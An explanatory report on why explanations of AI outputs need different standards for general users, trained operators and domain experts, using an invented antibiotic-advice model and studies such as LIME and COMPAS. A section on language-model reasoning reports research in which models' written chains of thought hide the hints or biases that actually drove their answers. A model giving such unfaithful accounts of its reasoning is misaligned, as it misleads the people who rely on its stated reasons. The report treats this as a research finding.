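# Why explainability and interpretability standards differ between general users, employed operators and domain specialists

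## What an explanation of an AI output is, and who receives it

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) output is the evidence or reasoning that accompanies the output or the process behind it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term this broadly to cover many kinds of system. The output might be a refused loan, a list of recommended films or the steering of a car. Interest in the subject dates from the expert systems of the 1980s. It revived when companies and public bodies took up machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to data, because many of the resulting models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some laws also require explanations. In the United States, for instance, a lender that refuses credit must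 disclose its principal reasons.

People want explanations of AI outputs for different purposes. An engineer repairing a system needs details that would only confuse someone who relies on its advice, and that person may need things explained that the engineer finds obvious.

### One recommendation, three recipients

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), another NIST report, describes a system that recommends for or against antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. It uses ten signs and symptoms, including fever, swollen tonsils with white patches or pus, swollen lymph nodes in the neck, cough and runny nose. For one patient, the system estimates a 5 to 10% chance of a bacterial illness. Because antibiotics don't work against viruses, it recommends not prescribing them.

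In Broniatowski's version, a prescribing physician receives this recommendation. Suppose instead three people receive it. The first is the patient, reading it in an app at home. The second is a telephone adviser with no medical degree, whose employer has trained her to use the system. She has a caller on the line and must either pass on the advice or send the caller to a doctor. The third is an infectious-disease physician, who can examine the patient and prescribe whatever she thinks is right.

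The model inside the system is a logistic regression, one of the simplest in machine learning. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, called a coefficient, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of zero corresponds to 50%. Here is the calculation with invented coefficients, for five of the inputs and a patient who has a fever, a cough and a runny nose:

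| Input | Coefficient | Present? | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.5 | | −1.5 |
| Fever | +1.0 | yes | +1.0 |
| White patches or pus on tonsils | +1.4 | no | 0 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | +1.1 | no | 0 |
| Cough | −1.0 | yes | −1.0 |
| Runny nose | −0.8 | yes | −0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **−2.3** |

A score of −2.3 gives a probability of about 9%. Suppose also that the system recommends antibiotics only above 50%.

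### Forms of explanation

The column of coefficients is already an explanation. Anyone who has it and the formula can redo the calculation for any patient and see exactly how the system arrives at its number. Doing this takes some comfort with arithmetic, and the patient still has to work out what 9% means for a sore throat.

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. Compared with someone who has no symptoms, this patient's fever raised the score by 1.0, while the cough and runny nose together lowered it by 1.8. For a model this simple, the attribution is the last column of the table. For complicated models, developers use tools such as LIME, which runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the case and fits a simple model to the outputs, or SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

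A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. If this patient had also had pus on the tonsils and swollen lymph nodes, the score would have been +0.2 and the system would have recommended antibiotics. Pus on the tonsils and no cough would also have led to that recommendation, with a score of +0.1. As Phillips and colleagues point out, quite different counterfactuals are often true of the same output. A system often supplies only one of them.

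Saliency maps are used for models that take images. If the system worked from a photograph of the throat, a saliency map would colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the result, and might highlight the tonsils. The map shows which parts of the image mattered but not how the model used them. Rudin (2018) illustrated this limit in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* with two maps of one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps looked nearly identical.

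Model documentation describes the system rather than any particular output. A model card, which is a prepared summary of a model, could record whose cases were in the antibiotic system's training data, how often the model was right, and which patients the developers did not intend it for. The telephone adviser may find that last item more useful than any number in the table.

Another kind of explanation is the reasons a language model writes when a person asks why it gave an answer. If the patient's app runs on a chatbot, the chatbot might write that a cough and a runny nose point to a virus. That is medically sensible, but it may or may not be what produced the recommendation. The technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation that are useful here. A *rationale* identifies causes that actually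 affected the system's decision, while a *justification* gives sufficient grounds for choosing that decision without assuming anything about what affected it. It is safest to treat a chatbot's stated reasons as justifications until somebody has shown that they are rationales.

### The model itself, or a description of it

For the antibiotic system, the table of coefficients is the model. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, a class that also includes decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions. One can also print out the millions of parameters in a neural network, but as ISO/IEC observe, a structure of that size does not usually hold its criteria in an intelligible way. Developers therefore apply a separate method, such as LIME, SHAP or saliency maps, to the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation.

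The two can look the same. A developer can fit a logistic regression to a neural network's outputs and present its coefficients in a table just like the one above, but the table would describe a different model from the one making the recommendations. Rudin objects that such an approximation must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. Even an approximation that agrees closely may reach the same predictions from different inputs. Her example is the prediction of re-arrest. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, an approximating model could "explain" a prediction by race and still match the original fairly well.

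Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly wherever the stakes are high. She argues that this often doesn't reduce accuracy, at least for data in which each input means something by itself, as a symptom does. But *No silver bullet*, an article on logically rigorous methods for analysing machine-learning models, argues that even so-called interpretable models need explaining, and that no rigorous definition of an interpretable model exists.

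Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output or a few, while a global explanation covers how the model works in general. In the table, the contributions are local and the coefficients are global. The patient is concerned with a single sore throat, so will mostly want a local explanation. A physician deciding whether her clinic should adopt the system has more use for a global one.

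### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues proposed four principles for any system that its makers intend, or that a rule requires, to be explainable.

1. *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
3. *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
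4. *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

A system can satisfy the principle of explanation by supplying any explanation, even a false or unintelligible one. The next two principles are meant to exclude such explanations. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was correct, so a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer.

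"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" illustrates knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the program should answer that it can find no bird. Given a blurred picture of a bird, it should answer that the image is too poor to identify the species. The antibiotic system could have the same two problems. If its developers built it from adult cases and a parent enters a toddler's symptoms, the question is outside what the system was designed for. If the system was designed for the question but gives a probability of 49%, its answer is barely more informative than a coin toss.

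A more accurate explanation can be less meaningful to the person receiving it. The full table is perfectly accurate but will mean little to most patients, while "This is almost certainly a virus" means a great deal to them but omits nearly everything about the calculation. Phillips and colleagues accept this tradeoff and compare it to a neuroscientist describing the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and her parents. They therefore allow different measures of explanation accuracy, depending on how much detail the recipient needs.

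### Two words with several meanings

Writers disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) complained in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that much of the literature confuses the two. ISO/IEC acknowledge the inconsistency and use "explainability" as an umbrella term for both. In August 2026, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger wrote in *In Terms of Explainability* that there was still no universally applicable definition, and they proposed a new one.

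Three usages matter most for comparing audiences. Broniatowski's comes from experimental psychology and Rudin's from machine learning. The third comes from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, whose standard 7001-2021 covers the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definitions in the draft standard.

| Source | Explainability | Interpretability, or the nearest paired term |
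|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski (NIST) | Whether one can describe the mechanism by which a system made a specific prediction | Whether a person can derive meaning from the output for a specific use |
| Rudin | A second model, built afterwards, accounts for an opaque one | The model's own form obeys constraints that make it useful to someone or true to the structure of the subject |
| Winfield and colleagues (IEEE draft) | How far non-experts have access to a system's internal state and decision-making | Transparency: honest information about the causes of an action, in a form meaningful to the recipient |

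These definitions lead to different labels for the same system. Under Broniatowski's definition, the table of coefficients makes the antibiotic system explainable. Rudin would call the system interpretable, and she reserves "explainable" for something she advises against. Under the IEEE draft, the table does little for explainability, because few patients could use it. The NIST and IEEE senses imply nearly opposite audiences, since Broniatowski expects descriptions of mechanism to suit mainly technical practitioners, while the IEEE draft ties explainability to people without expertise. A buyer who asks for "an explainable system" and a supplier who promises one could both be sincere and mean different products.

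From here on, this report uses Broniatowski's definitions of explainability and interpretability, because the three recipients want them in different proportions. *Explainability* is how far one can describe the mechanism that produced an output. *Interpretability* is how far a person can see what the output means for their own purpose. In the antibiotic case, explainability comes from the coefficients and the sum. Interpretability comes from a statement that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. *Explanation* covers both, in the broad sense that Phillips and colleagues gave it.

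### Who the recipients are

Leue and colleagues define an explanation as information that contributes to understanding by a representative member of some target group, in a given context and for a given goal. Their example is an internet-connected coffee machine, whose target groups could be consumers, maintenance workers and software developers.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), a comparison of explainable AI with the EU's AI Act, covers two of the several ways to group people for AI systems. One divides them by role into developers, users, deployers and affected parties. The other divides them by expertise into AI novices, data experts and AI experts. Neither handles the antibiotic example well. The infectious-disease physician may know no more about machine learning than her patient does, which would make them both novices. Grouping by role puts her and the telephone adviser together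 as users. These people differ in how much they know about infections and whether anyone has trained them to work with the system.

A *general user* is a person who uses a system or is affected by its output but has no training in the system or its subject. This includes both the patient with the app and a patient who never sees the app but whose clinic relied on it.

An *employed operator* is trained to use the system as part of a job, and acts on its outputs or oversees it. The telephone adviser knows what the screen shows and when her instructions require a doctor, but she cannot judge whether a throat infection is bacterial.

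A *domain specialist* is an expert in the system's subject. The physician can bring in facts that the model lacks. In Broniatowski's example, an expert might prescribe antibiotics despite the system's recommendation because the patient is especially susceptible to bacterial infection. The physician also uses the system as part of her job, but she belongs in this group because of her medical knowledge.

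Domain specialists differ from *technical specialists*, the developers, validators and auditors who examine the model itself, though people often call both "experts". IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists people with this kind of task among those the published standard serves: certifiers who scrutinise a system's processes, and investigators who trace what happened inside it before an accident. Broniatowski notes that a developer without domain knowledge can use a detailed account of the mechanism to check that a model meets its accuracy target, but may still not see what the target implies for the people using the model. Someone with domain knowledge but no training in machine learning will probably find the same account confusing. Some people have both kinds of knowledge, but a hospital cannot assume that its physicians do. The infectious-disease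 physician can judge whether it makes medical sense for a cough to count against a bacterial cause, but a technical specialist would need to find out whether the physician's table is the real model or only an approximation of another one.

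## Explaining an output and judging how well a model works

If a technical specialist confirms that the physician's table is the real model, the physician knows how the antibiotic system arrived at 9% for this patient. But she can't work out from the table how often the system is wrong about such patients.

An explanation of an output describes what happened inside the system to produce it. Judging how well the system works requires running it on many cases with known outcomes and counting how often, and for which cases, its outputs are correct. The percentage of correct outputs is the system's decision accuracy. Explanation accuracy, also called faithfulness, is the percentage of explanations that correctly describe what produced the output. Phillips and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation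 accuracy.

### One thousand outputs

Imagine that the developers replace the logistic regression with a neural network, which nobody can read, and add a separate program that writes a sentence of reasons for each recommendation. A tester runs both on 1,000 past patients whose laboratory results showed whether the illness was bacterial. She also experiments on the network to find out which of the sentences are faithful. (In practice an explanation can be partly faithful, but a yes or no keeps the arithmetic simple.) Her invented results are:

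| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| **Wrong output** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Decision accuracy is 90% and explanation accuracy is 76%.

In 700 cases the patient gets good advice and an accurate explanation of how the network produced it. The explanation may still be alarming, because it could show that the network relied on which clinic sent the form and happened to be right.

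In 200 cases the advice is good but the explanation is false. A patient who only follows the advice is not harmed, but the explanation can mislead someone who relies on it. A physician might override a correct recommendation because the stated reason is poor, or expect the network to treat a runny nose the same way next time, even though the runny nose did not affect this recommendation.

Readers have the best chance of catching the 60 wrong outputs that come with faithful explanations. If the explanation shows that the network did not use the patient's swollen lymph nodes, a physician may well object, but the patient probably won't.

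The remaining 40 are the most dangerous because the advice is wrong and the sentence hides why. The sentence might be a sensible remark about coughs and viruses, which would make a physician more likely to accept the error.

Someone who receives a single output cannot tell which of these groups it belongs to. Even if they knew that its explanation was faithful, they would learn little about whether the output was correct, because 92% of outputs with faithful explanations are correct (700 of 760), compared with 83% of the others (200 of 240).

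A buyer also can't work out the table from the two headline figures. With 900 correct outputs and 760 faithful explanations, the number of errors that come with a faithful explanation could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Either figure can also change without the other. If 900 of the patients had a virus, a program that always answered "virus" would score 90% too, and the explanation "this program always answers 'virus'" would be faithful every time. A developer could also attach the same stock sentence to every output of an excellent network and get an explanation accuracy close to zero.

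In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that draw heatmaps over mammograms to show what a lesion-detecting network responded to. They used 150 synthetic images, half with a lesion, and varied the simulated X-ray dose and image angle. The network's accuracy stayed stable while the heatmaps shifted noticeably. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this change. The heatmaps may still have been faithful, since the network may have reached the same answer by a different route.

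### The argument from reliability

If the network's 90% beats every alternative, a clinic might reasonably ask why it needs the sentences at all. Several writers on medical AI think that it doesn't. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine already relies on treatments and judgements that nobody can fully explain.
2. Patients need correct results, and testing measures these directly.
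3. Explanations of opaque models are often inaccurate, and can persuade people to accept bad outputs.
4. Therefore a clinic may rely on a well-tested system without an explanation, and should not give up accuracy to get one.

Medical history offers some support for judging a treatment by its results rather than by how well it can be explained. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies based on a plausible theory, that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability, but reports that some opponents call giving it priority a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque system finds more tumours than an interpretable one, choosing the interpretable one could lead to more deaths.

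In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use a theory called computational reliabilism to explain why test results are enough to justify believing a system's output. Under this theory, a physician is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program because the program is reliable, even though they can't follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can establish reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, analysis of whether results survive changes to the model's assumptions, a record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

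Durán and Jongsma argue that a system's reliability justifies physicians in believing its output, but that physicians still need to deliberate about whether to follow its recommendation. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first.

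### Drugs, scanners and algorithms

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, points out that the mechanism of aspirin stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, while people decide how an algorithm works. If a developer could have built the system differently, the fact that nobody knows how it works is partly the result of a design choice.

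Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, raise a different objection, that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand and control the ways they can fail. Durán and Jongsma use a similar example for the opposite purpose. Physicians work with MRI scanners they don't fully understand and are still held responsible for the results.

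These two claims are compatible. A hospital needs somebody who understands how the scanner fails, but that person needn't be the physician who reads the scan. The same could be true of an algorithm. If so, the comparison supports letting the physician use the algorithm without a full explanation, but only if somebody else has examined it properly.

### What an average leaves out

Test results describe groups of cases. Suppose that 800 of the tester's 1,000 patients were adults and 200 were children, and that the network was right about 760 of the adults (95%) and 140 of the children (70%). The overall figure is still 90%, but it would badly mislead a parent. A good tester would report the two groups separately, but she can't do this for every combination of age, illness and medication because each group would have only a few patients.

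Someone who combines an output with what they know about the individual needs to know what the system has already counted. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. A judge could learn this from an explanation of the score, but not from its error rate.

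Researchers disagree about whether explanations help with individual cases. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations are useful for understanding a model in general but not for single cases, because users often can't tell whether an explanation of one output is sensible and fall back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same patch of pixels. But body mass index and blood glucose mean something on their own, so a clinician who learns that a prediction was based mainly on them can judge whether that is reasonable. Their reply seems right, though it assumes the explanation is faithful to the model.

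Results also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. In one postcode a toxic factory has been causing severe cancers, so when a scan is unclear the algorithm rightly leans towards a serious diagnosis for people who live there. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may go on sending patients from that postcode for surgery they don't need. This is hard to notice, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour sees the patient recover. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. But it may be easier to find with a faithful explanation that lists the postcode among the reasons, because a local doctor who knew about the factory could then raise the alarm.

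### High scores from spurious cues

A model can also score well by relying on what is usually called a spurious cue, a feature with no real connection to the question. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives the best-known example, a deliberately bad classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. The training photographs were chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow.

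The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At this point, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the parts of each photograph that most influenced its prediction, only 3 still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was easy, since the students had technical training and anybody can recognise snow, but more than a third of them had trusted the classifier after seeing only its predictions.

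The same paper contains a less artificial case. The researchers trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. On messages held back from training, it was right 94.0% of the time. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers then removed many such words by hand, trained a second classifier and tested both on web pages about the two subjects:

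| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| With many misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

People recruited online, who knew a little about religion but were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the better of two classifiers when they saw explanations from both side by side. Anyone who had chosen by the usual test score would have picked the worse one.

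Spurious cues also occur in medical images. Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to use signs of which machine took the image. Rudin describes the cue as the word "portable" printed on the X-ray. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes it as the signature of an emergency-room device, whose patients were much more likely to have pneumonia. The cue raised the network's score on the original data but would be useless in a clinic with different equipment.

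Defenders of testing can fairly reply that a second test, on web pages, showed the original text classifier was worse, and that hospitals can likewise test on data from elsewhere. But somebody has to guess what should be different about the new data. An explanation can supply that guess, though not always. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, acknowledge research by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanations could fail to expose spurious cues.

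### Reasons owed to the person affected

Some people are entitled to an explanation however accurate the model is. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give its principal reasons and, in the words of the regulation that Broniatowski quotes, "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule therefore requires explanation accuracy. A lender could predict defaults better than any competitor and still break the rule by giving an applicant a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal. The applicant might then work to pay off a debt that had not affected the decision.

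Véliz and colleagues extend the point to medicine. When an opaque system recommends chemotherapy, patient and doctor can't find out whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain, an assumption the patient might disagree with if she knew about it. Durán and Jongsma would answer that the problem is a lack of choice rather than opacity. A system could list several suitable treatments with their risks, and the doctor could discuss them with the patient without explaining the algorithm. This would probably satisfy many patients, but it has no obvious counterpart for the loan applicant, who has no options to choose from and needs to know what to contest.

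### When explanations mislead

The premise that explanations can mislead is the best supported of the three. Rudin's example of race and re-arrest resembles a real case. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model could represent, so it may not use race. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe another study, in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

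Durán and Jongsma argue that a person who uses a second algorithm to explain an opaque one has to trust the second algorithm, which may itself be opaque. It could also have left out variables that matter. Using a third algorithm to explain the second would raise the same problem.

Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heatmaps on chest X-rays were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, although some clinics already use them for quality assurance. This result is ambiguous because a misplaced heatmap may misrepresent what the network responded to, or may accurately show that the network responded to the wrong thing.

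Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend post-hoc explanations. They argue that just as scientists learn from idealised models that are false in detail, a doctor may learn from an approximation how a system's output would change if a symptom changed. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict such changes. They also point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. Trials with clinicians have had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may raise a clinician's trust without helping her tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

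Explanations therefore need testing too, but this doesn't mean that a good decision score makes them unnecessary. As Cinà and colleagues remark, many researchers misuse statistical significance tests, but few people conclude that science should abandon them.

### Reasons written by language models

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people mistakenly accepted these steps as the reasons for the answer because the steps look like reasoning and models that write them get more questions right. A higher score is evidence that a model answers accurately, not that its steps show how it reached the answer. Developers who judge a chain of thought by whether the final answer is correct give the model no particular incentive to make the chain faithful.

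Experiments confirm that the two can separate. Researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Often the answer follows the hint and the chain doesn't mention it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, collects several variants, and they match the cells of the table above:

- When the hint is the correct answer, models often invent a derivation that leads to it. The output is correct and the explanation is unfaithful.
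- When researchers reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, models may change their answer and give logical-sounding reasons that leave out the order. If the new answer is wrong, the case belongs with the 40.
- Models sometimes make an error in the written steps and correct it without changing the text. The answer is right, but the steps as written don't lead to it.

Because experiments with planted hints might seem contrived, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without them. It still found models whose stated reasoning hid systematic biases or took illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely. The paper concludes that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting reasons to doubt an answer than for confirming that it is right. An error in the steps is a reason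 for doubt, although the model may have silently corrected it and reached the right answer. Finding no errors is much weaker evidence about whether the answer is right.

A tester also could not publish a single faithfulness figure for a model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier experiments that shortened or paraphrased chains of thought, or inserted mistakes into them, suggest that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning. A chatbot that explains its arithmetic faithfully might not do the same for its advice on sore throats.

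### Rudin's alternative

Using models that people can read directly, as Rudin recommends, would avoid most of these difficulties. Explanation accuracy is then 100% by construction, so the tester can concentrate on decision accuracy.

Her main evidence that this needn't reduce accuracy is a comparison with COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors and a formula its owner keeps secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched the same kind of data for simple rules and produced a model that can be stated in full in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and false predictions. The short model also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks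 mistype 1% of entries, more than half of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team could see what a model was doing, find faults in the data and correct them.

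She suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. Under the stricter one, nobody could deploy an opaque model where an equally accurate readable one exists. Under the weaker one, anyone who introduced an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task, so that others could judge whether the opacity was worth it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that replacing opaque models with transparent ones would help, because transparency itself rests on opaque processes. That objection works against a second algorithm that explains the first, but has much less force against the three CORELS rules, which a judge can apply by hand. Durán and Jongsma make a stronger case when they ask whether building only interpretable systems would defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to handle quantities of data that people can't. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models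 have sometimes struggled to match opaque ones on complex tasks. Rudin's clearest examples use tables of data such as age and prior offences. She thinks some forms of interpretability are possible for images without losing accuracy, but accepts that they are harder to define. No readable model matches the ability of a general-purpose chatbot, so her stricter rule would permit the chatbot.

A readable model can also be a poor one. The short model matches COMPAS, but that doesn't show whether either is accurate enough to help decide who goes to prison. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI matters because it can undermine efforts to make sure a model works in new settings and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. By those standards, a readable model has an advantage only if someone reads it and can recognise what is wrong with it.

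### What each audience can check

How much of this a person can do alone depends on what they know and what they can observe. Almost anyone can spot a very inaccurate system in a task they understand. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that participants didn't trust a classifier that was right 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it. Smaller differences in accuracy are much harder to see. A physician might follow up 20 of the antibiotic system's recommendations and find two mistakes, which suggests an accuracy of 90%. But a system that is right only 80% of the time will make two mistakes or fewer in about one in five samples of 20. The telephone adviser may never learn what happened to her callers, and the patient has only their own sore throat to judge from.

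| Recipient | Can check without a tester | Must take on trust from a tester |
|---|---|---|
| General user | Whether the system has the right facts about them | How often it is right about people like them; whether the reasons it gives are the real ones |
| Employed operator | Whether the case falls within the written limits for using the system | Whether those limits are in the right place; how often the system is right within them; whether its reasons are the real ones |
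| Domain specialist | Whether the stated reasons make sense in the subject; whether the output fits evidence that the system lacks | How often the system is right across many cases and places; whether its reasons are the real ones |

All three depend on someone else to assess decision accuracy. They also do so for explanation accuracy, unless they can read the model and know it is the one in use. The physician can also recognise a bad reason, but this only helps if that reason actually produced the output. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* argues that users shouldn't have to determine whether a system's process is good enough, or force changes when it isn't, and calls for independent audits and clearer liability.

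Testers in turn depend on other people. In the antibiotic example, the tester needs laboratory results to know which of the 1,000 outputs were correct. In the chest X-ray example, a technical specialist could show that the network responds to a mark in the corner of the image, but might need a radiologist to tell her that the mark only identifies the machine.

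## Describing a mechanism and conveying a meaning

In the X-ray example, the technical specialist describes a mechanism and the radiologist supplies its meaning. Broniatowski argues that people understand mechanisms and meanings through different mental processes, so engineers should set separate requirements for explainability and interpretability. A statement of meaning connects the output to the system's purpose and to a decision someone has to make.

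His shortest example is a car's "check engine" light. The mechanism might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. For the driver, the light means the car needs a mechanic. The driver can act on that without knowing about the fuel flow, which might not tell them what to do anyway.

His example of an algorithm that recommends a landlord reject a rental application is closer to the cases that laws on explanation cover. An analyst would describe the mechanism by listing the coefficients of a logistic regression, putting in the applicant's details and showing that the resulting probability falls below the cut-off. The meaning is that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, and that they could improve their chances by building one. To understand this, the applicant needs to know why landlords care about rental histories, but doesn't need any knowledge of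 machine learning.

Mechanism and meaning are harder to separate here than in the car example. As with a refused loan, the explanation "You have no rental history" is useful to an applicant only if the missing history actually lowered the score. The applicant doesn't need to see the model's coefficients, but somebody has to check the explanation against them.

Broniatowski also draws on Jens Rasmussen, who studied how engineers think about complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Rasmussen arranged descriptions of a system in a hierarchy, with its purpose at the top and its physical parts at the bottom. For a system that recommends loans, the levels might be the recommendation, the credit score, the neural network, the computation and the workstation. Moving down a level answers "how?" and moving up answers "why?". A low credit score is therefore both part of the mechanism behind a refusal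 and the meaning of the network's output. This suggests that the difference between mechanism and meaning is often one of degree.

### Gist and verbatim

The psychological part of the argument comes from fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making associated with the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people store several representations of what they see. A *verbatim* representation is the exact detail, such as "9%". A *gist* is its simple meaning, such as "almost certainly not bacterial". People form both in parallel, drawing on what they already know for the gist rather than deriving it from the verbatim detail.

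When people make a decision, they prefer to use the least precise gist that still separates the options. Here is an invented example, in which a physician chooses between two antibiotics:

| Level | What the physician has in mind | When this is enough to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Some or none | One drug causes rashes and the other doesn't | Only one drug carries the risk |
| More or less | Both cause rashes, but the first causes more | Both carry the risk, and they are otherwise equal |
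| Exact number | The first causes rashes in 6% of patients and cures 95%; the second causes them in 2% and cures 91% | The drug that causes fewer rashes also cures fewer people |

The physician has to apply values to reach a conclusion from any of these representations. She has to think that rashes are bad, and in the last row she also has to decide how many rashes a cure is worth.

### The antibiotic advice in two forms

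Here are both accounts of the advice to the patient with a fever, a cough and a runny nose, using the invented coefficients from earlier:

| Mechanism | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The system multiplied each symptom by its coefficient. | Antibiotics would almost certainly not help you get better. |
| The results and the starting value add up to −2.3. | They could give you unpleasant side effects. |
| A score of −2.3 corresponds to a 9% chance of a bacterial illness. | Taking them unnecessarily could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria. |
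| Because 9% is below the 50% cut-off, the system recommends no antibiotics. | It is therefore better not to take them. |

Both columns end with the same recommendation but share almost nothing else. Nobody could work out from the coefficients that antibiotics have side effects, or from the side effects that the cough lowered the score.

The first line of the meaning column also contains a judgement, because somebody has to decide that a 9% chance, or about one in eleven, counts as "almost certainly not". For a chance of 5 to 10%, Broniatowski's version calls the likelihood that antibiotics would help "virtually nil". But he notes that an expert physician might treat the same chance as small but real, and prescribe because it is better to be safe than sorry. Both are reasonable gists of one number. Whoever writes the patient's version chooses between them, and so makes part of the decision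 for the patient.

### How an expert and a novice read the same figure

Broniatowski gives a hypothetical example in which a computer scientist compares programs for detecting malicious behaviour online. One is 26.7% accurate and another is 52.4% accurate. A novice would probably choose the second.

The computer scientist knows that the two possible answers are equally common in the data, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. For her, the gist of 52.4% is that the program has essentially no accuracy. The program that scores 26.7% does have some accuracy, because reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

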